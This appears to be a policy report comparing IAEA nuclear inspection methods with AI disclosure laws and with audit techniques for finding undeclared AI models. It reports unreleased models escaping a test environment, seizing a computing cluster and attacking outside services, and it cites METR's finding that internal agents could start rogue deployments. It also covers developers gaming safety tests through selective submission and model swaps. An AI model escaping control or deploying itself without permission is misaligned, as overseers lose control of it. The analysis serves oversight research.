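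Centrifuges enrich uranium as a gas. When a little of it leaks, it reacts with moisture in the air and settles as dust, which can stay in cracks and pipes for years. Each particle records past work because it keeps the isotope mix the gas had when it leaked. Natural uranium contains about 0.72% uranium-235 almost everywhere on Earth, so a particle well above or below that level means that somebody enriched uranium. Traces of uranium-236 mean that the uranium has been in a reactor.

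Uranium traces are hard to remove. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran until August, by which time it had renovated the building. The samples still contained enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

But inspectors cannot tell from a particle alone who made it or where. Iran had said that the highly enriched particles came from second-hand parts, and in 2005 the IAEA found this largely true after comparing the particles with Pakistani components. A similar question arose in January 2023 at Fordow, an enrichment plant that Iran had by then declared, when samples contained particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared that it was enriching to 60%. Iran blamed a brief fluctuation while it changed the equipment's settings, and the agency eventually accepted that the evidence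 was consistent with this.

The Protocol also lets inspectors sample air, water and soil across a wide area, which could in principle detect a plant whose location they don't know. They cannot do this until the Board has approved the method and the arrangements.

### Access at short notice

If questions remain, the IAEA can ask for complementary access, a short-notice visit under the Protocol. It must normally give 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons. Inspectors already on a nuclear site need to give only two hours' notice to see another building there, or less in exceptional cases.

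Inspectors may pick any spot on a nuclear site or at a mine to check that nothing undeclared is there, even if they suspect nothing. At a declared factory or laboratory elsewhere, they can get access only to resolve a question or an inconsistency.

At a location the state has not declared, inspectors may at first take only environmental samples. If the results don't settle the question, they may then look around and use radiation detectors. These rights are narrower than the common phrase "snap inspections anywhere" suggests. A state that cannot let inspectors in must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them at a neighbouring place or by other means. A state may also ask for managed access, which protects unrelated secrets.

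A day's notice doesn't defeat a nuclear inspection, because a state can't remove a centrifuge hall or clean up all the uranium dust overnight. The same notice would be far too long for an AI inspection that was looking for a file, because a developer could delete the file in that time.

### The yearly conclusion

Each year the IAEA publishes a conclusion for each state. If the state has no Protocol in force, the agency concludes only that *declared* nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. If it has one, and staff have finished their evaluation and found no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the agency draws the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material stayed in peaceful use.

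The IAEA's figures for 2024 cover 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. Of these, 137 also had the Protocol, and 75 received the broader conclusion, Morocco for the first time. For 61 others with the Protocol, the agency could vouch only for declared material, which usually means its evaluation is unfinished, not that it suspects anything. A later IAEA count put the number of states with the Protocol in force at 144 on 30 June 2025, including six without comprehensive agreements. The Arms Control Association still gave 144 in September 2026.

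So the agency gave its strongest assurance for about two in five of the states it was supposed to check for completeness. The others include many small countries with hardly any nuclear material, but also Brazil and Argentina, which both enrich uranium. Brazil opposes making the Protocol the standard, and NPT members discussed a draft text under which joining would be a "sovereign decision" but the Protocol would be binding once in force, according to Hiroshima for Peace. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows that Algeria signed in February 2018 but had still not brought the Protocol into force at the end of 2024.

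The broader conclusion allows inspectors to visit less often and extends the target for detecting a loss of used reactor fuel from three months to a year. The reasoning is that stolen fuel is of little use without a secret plant to process it, and the agency has already looked for one.

Nobody can calculate how likely the conclusion is to be right, because there is no list of secret plants to sample from. A finding of "no indication" is only as reassuring as the search was thorough, so the record of past searches matters.

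### Who found the hidden programmes

| Case | Who found it first, and how | Time since the work began | Was the Protocol in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran: enrichment plant | An Iranian exile group announced it in August 2002; Western intelligence services probably knew already | 17 years for the centrifuge programme, about one or two for the building | No |
| Fordow, Iran: enrichment plant under a mountain | Western intelligence; Iran told the IAEA days before American, British and French leaders revealed it in September 2009 | Two years by Iran's account, perhaps seven according to satellite images | No; Iran had stopped applying it in 2006 |
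| Turquzabad, Iran: store for equipment and material | Israel, which made it public in 2018, after taking an archive of documents from Tehran | About 15 years after the programme behind it wound down | Iran was applying it provisionally |
| Libya: centrifuge programme | American and British intelligence, through Khan's network | Eight years after a decision to step up the work, over 20 after the first undeclared experiments | No |
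| Dair Alzour, Syria: reactor | Israel, reportedly from photographs on a Syrian official's computer | About six years | No |
| South Korea: laser enrichment and plutonium experiments | The government reported them itself in August 2004 | Four years for the laser work, 22 for the plutonium | Yes, since February 2004 |

The IAEA was not the first to find the undeclared activity in any of these cases. It learned of Libya's programme only in December 2003, when the Libyan government announced that it was giving the programme up. Libya had begun secret talks with Britain and the United States that March, and in October the two countries had stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The IAEA checked what Libya had after the announcement, but intelligence agencies had already found the programme.

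Inspections worked less well in Syria. Israel bombed a reactor there in September 2007, and the United States did not tell the IAEA about it until April 2008. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's head, complained publicly that nobody had told him sooner. By the time inspectors made their only visit to the site, in June 2008, Syria had cleared the rubble and put up a new building. They still found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli missiles and refused further visits. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building had "very likely" been a reactor. If the United States and Israel had shared what they knew before the attack, inspectors could have asked to see the reactor itself, though Syria might have refused.

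The exile group correctly reported a nuclear site at Natanz but thought it was for making reactor fuel. Analysts at an American institute later used satellite images to identify it as an enrichment plant. The half-built plant did not by itself break a reporting rule, because at the time Iran did not have to describe a new facility until 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it. Iran had already broken the rules, though, by testing centrifuges with undeclared uranium.

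Israel had a motive to mislead, since it was campaigning against the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's programme, but its lead from the Tehran archive was good. Inspectors found uranium particles at Turquzabad in 2019, and the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concluded that Turquzabad and two other undeclared places had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. Sampling let the agency check the lead without trusting Israel.

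South Korea comes closest to a success for the Protocol. Scientists at a government institute had separated less than a gram of plutonium in 1982 and enriched about a fifth of a gram of uranium with lasers in 2000, some of it to 77%. The government said it learned of the laser work while preparing its first declaration under the Protocol. Inspectors had already found plutonium traces near an old research reactor in Seoul in the late 1990s. In 2002 and 2003 they asked to visit the laser laboratory, but South Korea refused because the Protocol was not yet in force. The government was willing to cooperate, but it had overlooked or ignored its own scientists' work until the Protocol required a more detailed declaration.

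The list of programmes that came to light doesn't show that the search fails. It leaves out any that a government dropped, or never started, because it expected inspectors to notice. It also leaves out programmes that nobody has found. No state with the Protocol fully in force is known to have run a hidden weapons programme, but this pattern in the last column is hard to interpret because a state planning such a programme has good reason not to join.

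The record shows that inspectors rarely found undeclared sites themselves. Once told where to look, however, they were very good at determining what had happened there, even when the site had been renovated, bombed or bulldozed.

### Iran since June 2025

Countries can also withdraw access. Iran applied the Protocol without ratifying it from 2003 to 2006 and again under the 2015 agreement, which the United States left in 2018. In February 2021, Iran wrote to the IAEA that it would stop applying the Protocol on February 23, according to an ABC 17 News timeline. Inspectors kept their access to declared nuclear material but lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and where it kept them.

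Meanwhile, the declared stock of highly enriched uranium grew to more than 400 kg, according to the IAEA's head. At 60% enrichment, that contains about 240 kg of uranium-235, or more than nine of the agency's significant quantities.

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined in. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors have never seen the plant, even though Iran declared it, and the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

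The IAEA (2025) reported that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had not touched. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with more strikes on nuclear facilities (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). That June, after the two sides had signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). But in the quarter before the IAEA's Board met in November, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, and Iran had still not said what had happened to its highly enriched uranium (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

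Iran's government called normal inspections under attack "materially impracticable", according to Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). In November its ambassador to the IAEA said that holding Iran responsible for the lack of inspections would reverse cause and effect, as the Iranian state broadcaster reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The bombing did stop the inspection of 13 June 2025, but Iran has chosen to refuse inspections since then. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied at the Board that, by Grossi's account, no technical obstacle remains and inspectors are ready to return.

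Even if inspectors are allowed back, the gap in their records will remain a problem. They had verified the uranium for years, and those checks let them notice any change. After a year and a half without them, inspectors would have to find the stock and measure it again, and any shortfall could be due to theft, destruction in the bombing or bad bookkeeping.

### The US–Saudi agreement of 2026

In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a civil nuclear cooperation agreement that could allow uranium enrichment in the kingdom after a two-year joint study. Saudi Arabia has no power reactor yet and no Additional Protocol, and its crown prince has said it would build a bomb if Iran did. Instead of using the Protocol, the two governments negotiated their own inspection terms, which the IAEA is to carry out once its Board approves them.

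| | Additional Protocol | US–Saudi terms |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 24 hours, or two if inspectors are already on the site | The same |
| Where inspectors can go at short notice | Nuclear sites, mines, related factories and laboratories, and undeclared locations for samples | "Covered sites", where the two countries' joint work takes place |
| Mining | All uranium mines | Apparently not mines that Saudi Arabia runs alone |
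| Imports | Listed equipment from any country, if the IAEA asks | Nuclear materials and technology from the United States |
| If a visit leaves a question open | Inspectors can ask to go elsewhere | The two governments consult the IAEA |

According to the Arms Control Association's reading of the negotiators' text, inspectors may verify the "correctness and completeness" only of information about the covered sites. That information could be complete even if the country had a second, undeclared enrichment plant elsewhere. The association also quotes the US government's assessment, which refers to confidence against "diversion", the problem that the pre-1991 system already dealt with.

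The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) defends the deal as meeting the highest standards of non-proliferation and giving American companies a large role. In a report to Congress, the Trump administration argued that American involvement would make the Saudi programme more transparent, a claim that the Arms Control Association finds unconvincing without the Protocol. Supporters also argue that, if the United States stayed out, Russia or China would step in and ask for less. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, takes this seriously, and agrees with supporters that the American "gold standard" is a misleading yardstick, since only two of 26 current US agreements meet it. (That standard also bans enrichment. On the Protocol alone the Saudi terms are much more unusual: Menton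 counts only Argentina and Brazil as partners without one, and they have a joint inspection system of their own.)

In November, Grossi called the terms "very satisfactory" but acknowledged that the Protocol provides more access. The Jerusalem Post notes that he was then running for UN secretary-general and needed the United States at least not to oppose him. That is a reason to treat his praise with caution, but not to dismiss it. The terms only add to what Saudi Arabia must already accept, so the IAEA can still request a special inspection anywhere in the country. The Saudis had refused the Protocol for over a decade, so the realistic alternative may have been no extra inspections.

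The defence is strongest if Saudi Arabia's whole programme stays within the agreement, where American engineers would work in the same buildings. Menton mainly asks what happens if it does not. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia may after ten years enrich on its own or with another partner. Such a plant would presumably fall outside the short-notice terms, leaving inspectors there with only the powers of the basic agreement. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (3 December 2026), AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, expects the deal to take effect later that month. Other buyers may then ask for the same terms. In *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent*, the Council on Foreign Relations names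 the United Arab Emirates, which accepted both the Protocol and a ban on enrichment, as a country that might want its own conditions relaxed.

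## What AI developers must disclose now, and what the rules leave out

The rules in place in December 2026 impose duties on AI developers when particular events occur, mainly the release of a large model or a serious accident. Neither EU law nor the main American laws require a developer to report a complete list of its models, training runs and data centres, so a developer can leave a great deal undisclosed without breaking them.

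### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) comes closest to a nuclear-style duty to declare. Its strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Notice can come before training ends because, according to the Act's preamble, companies allocate computing power for large runs in advance and so know whether they will reach the threshold.

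The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep technical documents that the Commission can ask for. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that these disclosures go directly to regulators, whereas California makes developers publish theirs.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, though models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand further information from a company. If the information isn't enough to determine whether the company complies, the Commission can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying "incomplete" information.

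The Commission can also act on a model that its provider has not reported, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to such a model. But the Commission's powers to demand information and run tests apply to a particular model and its provider, so it needs a lead before it can use them. The IAEA had much the same problem with special inspections.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. The 5,000 H100 chips in the earlier example, running for 90 days at a realistic 40% of peak speed, would do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is three times the EU threshold but less than a third of California's.

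Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

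SB 53 also covers internal deployment, which most rules do not. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are confidential, though an earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public. Lawmakers dropped that provision and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the amendments.

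However, the duty covers only summaries of assessments, so developers do not have to list their models. Each developer decides in its own framework when internal use calls for an assessment. If it never assesses a model, it has nothing to send, and the office will not learn that the model exists. Skipping an assessment that the framework requires would be a breach, but it could go undetected.

The law gives the state no specific power to inspect a developer or test its models. The attorney general can sue, and separate provisions protect employees who report violations. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company would break the law if it claimed that none of its models could help make a biological weapon while hiding one that could, but it probably would not break the law by keeping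 quiet about an unreleased model.

In July 2026, during SB 53's first year, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the think tank IFP. SB 53 did not cover the hack (Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), apparently because of how it defines reportable incidents. Two of the four kinds require death or injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI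 asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The following month a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing its latest models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on loss of control. This may have violated SB 53, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The group could make the accusation because both the commitment and the release were public. Outsiders could not check a model used only inside the company in this way.

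### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports required by the two laws as identical. New York is stricter on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours.

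The more important difference may be that New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can write rules. It could therefore ask for more detail without a new statute. Illinois has also enacted a law on similar themes, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

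### The US federal government

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required American companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including planned ones. They also had to report the existence and location of any computing cluster with a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, about 50,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and current state laws do not require companies to declare hardware.

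The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a voluntary scheme. The head of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly creates no mandatory licence.

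The administration finalised the details in August but had not published them a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). They were still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the choice of models among the things outsiders did not know. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a list of models is complete, because they do not know which models belong on it. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold for compute or capability, so that developers at least know whether the government is reviewing them.

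The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a smaller group of users. The reported request is evidence of pressure over releases, but not of a duty to report what a company keeps for itself.

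SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised to bring in auditors. In September 2026 they signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Deadlines published in December give each company until 31 December to hire an external auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

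Congress may replace the state laws. A House draft in June would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override them, but would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The power to block releases would not by itself uncover a model its developer does not plan to release.

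### Voluntary testing by government institutes

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, test models by agreement with their developers. CAISI concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024, and a security specialist quoted in CPO Magazine says Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreements too.

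In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. As in other voluntary audits, the company supplies the model, and the institutes have no right to search for other models.

| Rule | What triggers a duty | What the developer reports | When | Who chooses what outsiders examine | May the authority look for unreported work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
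| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model for the EU market, trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP | The model's existence, serious incidents, documents on request | Within two weeks of reaching or foreseeing the threshold | The developer at first; the Commission can demand more | Partly; it needs a lead |
| California's SB 53 | Release or internal use of a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations; a critical incident | Public risk summaries, confidential summaries on internal use, incidents | At release; usually every three months; within 15 days of an incident | The developer | It has no specific power |
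| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Incidents within 72 hours | The developer | Depends on the new office's rules |
| Federal framework under Order 14409 | None; developers volunteer | Access to a covered model | Up to 30 days before release to other partners | The developer offers; the NSA decides whether the model is covered | No |
| CAISI and UK institute agreements | The company's consent | Access to a model | Usually before release | The developer, by negotiation | No |

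### What a developer can lawfully leave out

The largest gap is for models that never reach the market. The EU's notification duty applies to companies that market a model, and the Act's preamble exempts a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. California requires no public report on an unmarketed model, only the confidential summary if there has been an assessment. It is therefore usually legal not to disclose such a model. The OpenAI models in the July hack were unreleased, so this gap covers systems that can already do harm.

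There is another gap before release, even for models that a company plans to sell. California does not require developers to give notice when they begin a training run, and they do not have to publish a report until they release the model. Their staff could use the finished model for months before then. In the EU, a company is in breach if it knows that a planned run will cross the threshold but waits until release to say so. To prove the breach, the Commission would need to see the company's compute plans.

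Developers can lawfully omit any number of research runs below the threshold. A developer could do twelve experiments of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, more than 10²⁶ in total, without any of them reaching the EU threshold. Reporting a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP as 9 × 10²⁵ to escape California's rules would be a breach, but only the developer has the records. California's legislature told the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions so that outsiders can verify who is covered.

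The rules are less clear when a developer combines several runs. Engineers can sometimes average the weights of models trained separately from a common starting point and get a model that is better than any of them. Suppose two such models each took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The better reading of SB 53 is that both runs count towards the combined model's total, because the law lists what the total must "include" without limiting it to those items. The EU's wording, the "cumulative" computation used for training, also favours adding them up. On this reading, releasing the combined model without a report would be a breach. A developer might argue that only one run counts, because SB 53 refers to "the original training run" and later modifications, which fits a model built from one original run.

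A developer can also train a small model on text that a stronger one has written, a technique called distillation. The small model, or student, can pick up much of the teacher's ability for a fraction of the compute. A common rule of thumb for a model with $W$ weights and $T$ tokens (words or parts of words) is

$$\text{training}\approx 6WT,\qquad \text{generating text}\approx 2WT$$

A teacher model with 500 billion weights, trained on 40 trillion tokens, takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and crosses both thresholds. Generating a trillion tokens with it takes another 10²⁴, and training a student model with 100 billion weights on those tokens takes 6 × 10²³. The EU Act's preamble counts the compute used to generate training data but does not mention the compute used to train the teacher. The student's total is therefore 1.6 × 10²⁴, about a sixth of the EU threshold and under 2% of California's.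 A developer can lawfully leave the student out of its disclosures, though using a rival's model as the teacher may violate the rival's terms of service. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough, but only if the Commission knows about it.

Capability gained after training is harder to regulate with a compute threshold. Further fine-tuning counts towards California's total, but a developer can also improve a model without further training or any change to its weights, by letting it reason for longer, giving it better tools or running many copies together. California requires a new report only for a "substantially modified" model, and developers explain in their frameworks how they decide what is substantial. Staying silent about an improvement is lawful unless the developer's framework promises a fresh assessment.

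Finally, developers can split training between companies. Suppose one company trains a base model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and sells it to an unrelated company, which adds 2 × 10²⁵. The result is a frontier model under California's law, but the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", and each company can argue that it used too little. The attorney general could reply that the original run counts towards the buyer's total, so it is uncertain whether staying silent would break the law. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

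The buyer might also have little revenue. A company with billions from investors but no product yet does not count as "large" under California's rules, so when it releases a model it has to publish only basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses, and does not have to publish anything about risk.

The EU Act applies to any model sold in the EU, wherever the developer trained it, so moving training abroad is not enough to avoid it. The Act requires no declaration for a model trained outside the EU and not offered there. Governments' own projects mostly fall outside these rules too, because the EU Act excludes military systems and SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with a federal contract.

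### How much developers should have to disclose

These rules are narrow on purpose. According to its findings, SB 53 aims to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies whose systems are less advanced. Every additional report takes staff time and creates another document that a rival or hacker could steal. A list of unreleased models would show competitors what a company was planning.

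Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, long favoured transparency rules alone. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers of AI would take or how to test for them. He thought detailed rules might create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks, while disclosure would supply the evidence for better laws.

He now thinks the risks are clear enough to justify mandatory testing. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, much as the US aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft. Anthropic would have to comply too, which makes the proposal more credible, although smaller rivals might find compliance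 harder.

Amodei's plan would stop companies from declining tests, as they can when testing is voluntary. It would do less to make testing complete, because testers would still miss hidden models, and a per-model threshold would exclude distilled models and small research runs.

IFP asks for less than Amodei does. It wants Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automating AI research, the part of their business that outsiders see least. One of its concerns is that faster research could widen the gap between the AI a company uses internally and what the public can use. It recommends measures that would have little downside if the danger proves small, and a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI.

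Secrecy and cost are better arguments against broad testing than against a basic register of large models. A company already tracks which jobs run on its chips, so listing each large model with its date, compute and location would take little extra work. Developers could submit the list privately through California's confidential channel for internal-use summaries. Testing every checkpoint would be far more expensive, and an auditor would learn nothing from most of them.

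*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) tentatively proposes the widest duties. One option would require a company to use, for example, 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes. A company with 100,000 chips would then have 5,000 left for everything else. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check this split, and outside evaluators could test internal models.

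Because this rule covers all the company's computing power, it would catch small experiments, distillation and unreleased models without anyone having to decide which of them counts as a frontier model. But it would intrude much more deeply into the company's work, and a government with the power to set the shares could misuse that power. The auditors would also have to verify the company's total number of chips, for example that it had 100,000 and not 120,000.

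## Finding models that were left out of an audit

When outsiders test an AI model for safety, the developer usually chooses what they can access. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR accessed both through an API, which passes text to a model and returns its answers. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up.

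API access lets a tester find out what one version of a model can do. A version without safeguards is especially useful, because a tester who gets only refusals can't tell whether the model lacks an ability or the safeguards are blocking it. But the tester never handles the weights and has to trust the developer about which model is answering. Test questions also can't show whether customers get the same model, what other versions exist, or whether employees use a stronger one.

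### Choosing the best of many versions

A developer with many versions of a model can submit whichever does best on the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. Developers could test variants there privately and publish only the best result.

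The researchers simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200. Testing 20 of them privately raised the best score by about 50 points, compared with no private testing. On this scale, a model that leads another by $D$ points should win a share of the votes equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

which for 50 points is about 57%. A developer could gain that lead over an equally good rival just by submitting more variants.

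The study counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release in April 2025. Meta then advertised that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second, but the version it had submitted was tuned for conversation and was not the one people could download. When the site later ranked the downloadable version, it came 32nd. The site's operators replied to the study that a developer who submits fewer variants than a rival is not being treated unfairly. That may be so, but readers who see only the best of 27 scores still get the wrong idea of the other 26.

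A developer could pass a safety test by testing many variants of a model and submitting only one that passes. Suppose it has 20 variants, each with an independent 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. The auditor would see only the pass, so they need to know how many variants the developer tested before choosing which to submit.

### Checking that the public gets the tested model

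Researchers have developed ways to detect a swapped model from its answers alone. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does this for Meta's Llama models, which many companies host and sell access to. Because Meta publishes the weights, the researchers could run the original models and compare their answers with those from the companies' versions.

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so one mismatch proves nothing. The researchers instead collected several answers to each prompt from both sources and scored how similar each pair of answers was. If $\bar{k}_{AA}$ is the average similarity between two answers from source A, and $\bar{k}_{AB}$ the average between an answer from A and one from B, the test measures

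$$\bar{k}_{AA}+\bar{k}_{BB}-2\bar{k}_{AB}$$

The test measures how much the answers from two sources differ. The result is close to zero if both sources run the same model, and it grows if answers from one source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting the alterations that the researchers tried. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial services and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's original models. This need not mean fraud, since a company may, for example, store the weights less precisely to save money.

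If a model's weights are secret, an auditor could save its answers to a set of prompts during the audit and compare them with the public service's answers after release. But updates, filters and hidden instructions would also change the answers, so the auditor would have to ask about every difference. A dishonest developer could also evade the test. Cai, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based only on text work poorly when a provider makes subtle changes or uses a different model for only some requests.

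A firmer check is to compute a hash of the model's weights during the audit. A hash is a short code that changes if any of the weights change, so an auditor with access to the company's servers can later confirm that the company is still using the same weights.

### Stronger models that stay inside the company

Companies often have better models than the ones they have released, at least for a while. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick but held back Behemoth, a larger model that it said it had used to help train Maverick. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months. Anyone who tested only OpenAI's public products that summer would have underestimated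 how capable its best models were.

The public learned of these models because the companies chose to announce them. Testers have since begun to get access to other models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, and METR assessed each company as a whole instead of waiting for a release. This improves on testing a product just before launch, but a tester who receives a company's "most capable" model still needs an independent way to check that the company has nothing stronger.

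METR also concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's permission, but could not have made them very robust. Even an honest company's declaration would omit such a deployment.

### How financial auditors look for missing debts

Financial auditors have long dealt with a similar problem. A company may leave debts out of its accounts to look healthier, and an auditor cannot find the missing debts by checking the listed ones against invoices.

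To find missing debts, auditors carry out a search for unrecorded liabilities. They start with documents that exist whether or not the accountants recorded the debt, such as delivery notes, unpaid invoices and records of payments made in the weeks after the financial year ended. Then they check whether each debt appears in the accounts.

Suppose a company's financial year ends on 31 December and it pays a supplier $80,000 on 20 January. The delivery note shows that the goods arrived on 18 December, so the company owed the money at the end of the year, and its accounts are incomplete if they leave out the debt. Auditors may also write to regular suppliers that the company says it owes nothing, because leaving out a debt makes the balance owed to a supplier look smaller than it is.

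The search works because a debt leaves records that people keep for their own reasons. The supplier wants to be paid, and warehouse staff need to know what they have in stock. An AI model leaves similar records, because engineers need logs to diagnose crashed runs and the finance department has to pay the cloud provider.

### Building a complete list of models

Baker and colleagues observe that much of the work in checking any rule is identifying which models, data and code the developer used, so that the auditor can test them. To identify the models, an auditor can use the accountants' method of starting from records that the people who wrote the declaration did not prepare.

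| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training job logs | Runs on the company's clusters, including failed ones | Jobs that bypassed the scheduling software, or whose logs someone deleted |
| Stored checkpoints | Models that still exist, including copies from elsewhere | Files that someone deleted or moved |
| Internal access lists | Models that employees can use, often under code names | A model that a few people run directly |
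| Evaluation runs | Models that staff thought worth testing, and variants that did badly | A model that nobody tested |
| Cloud bills | Training on rented chips | Work that a partner paid for |

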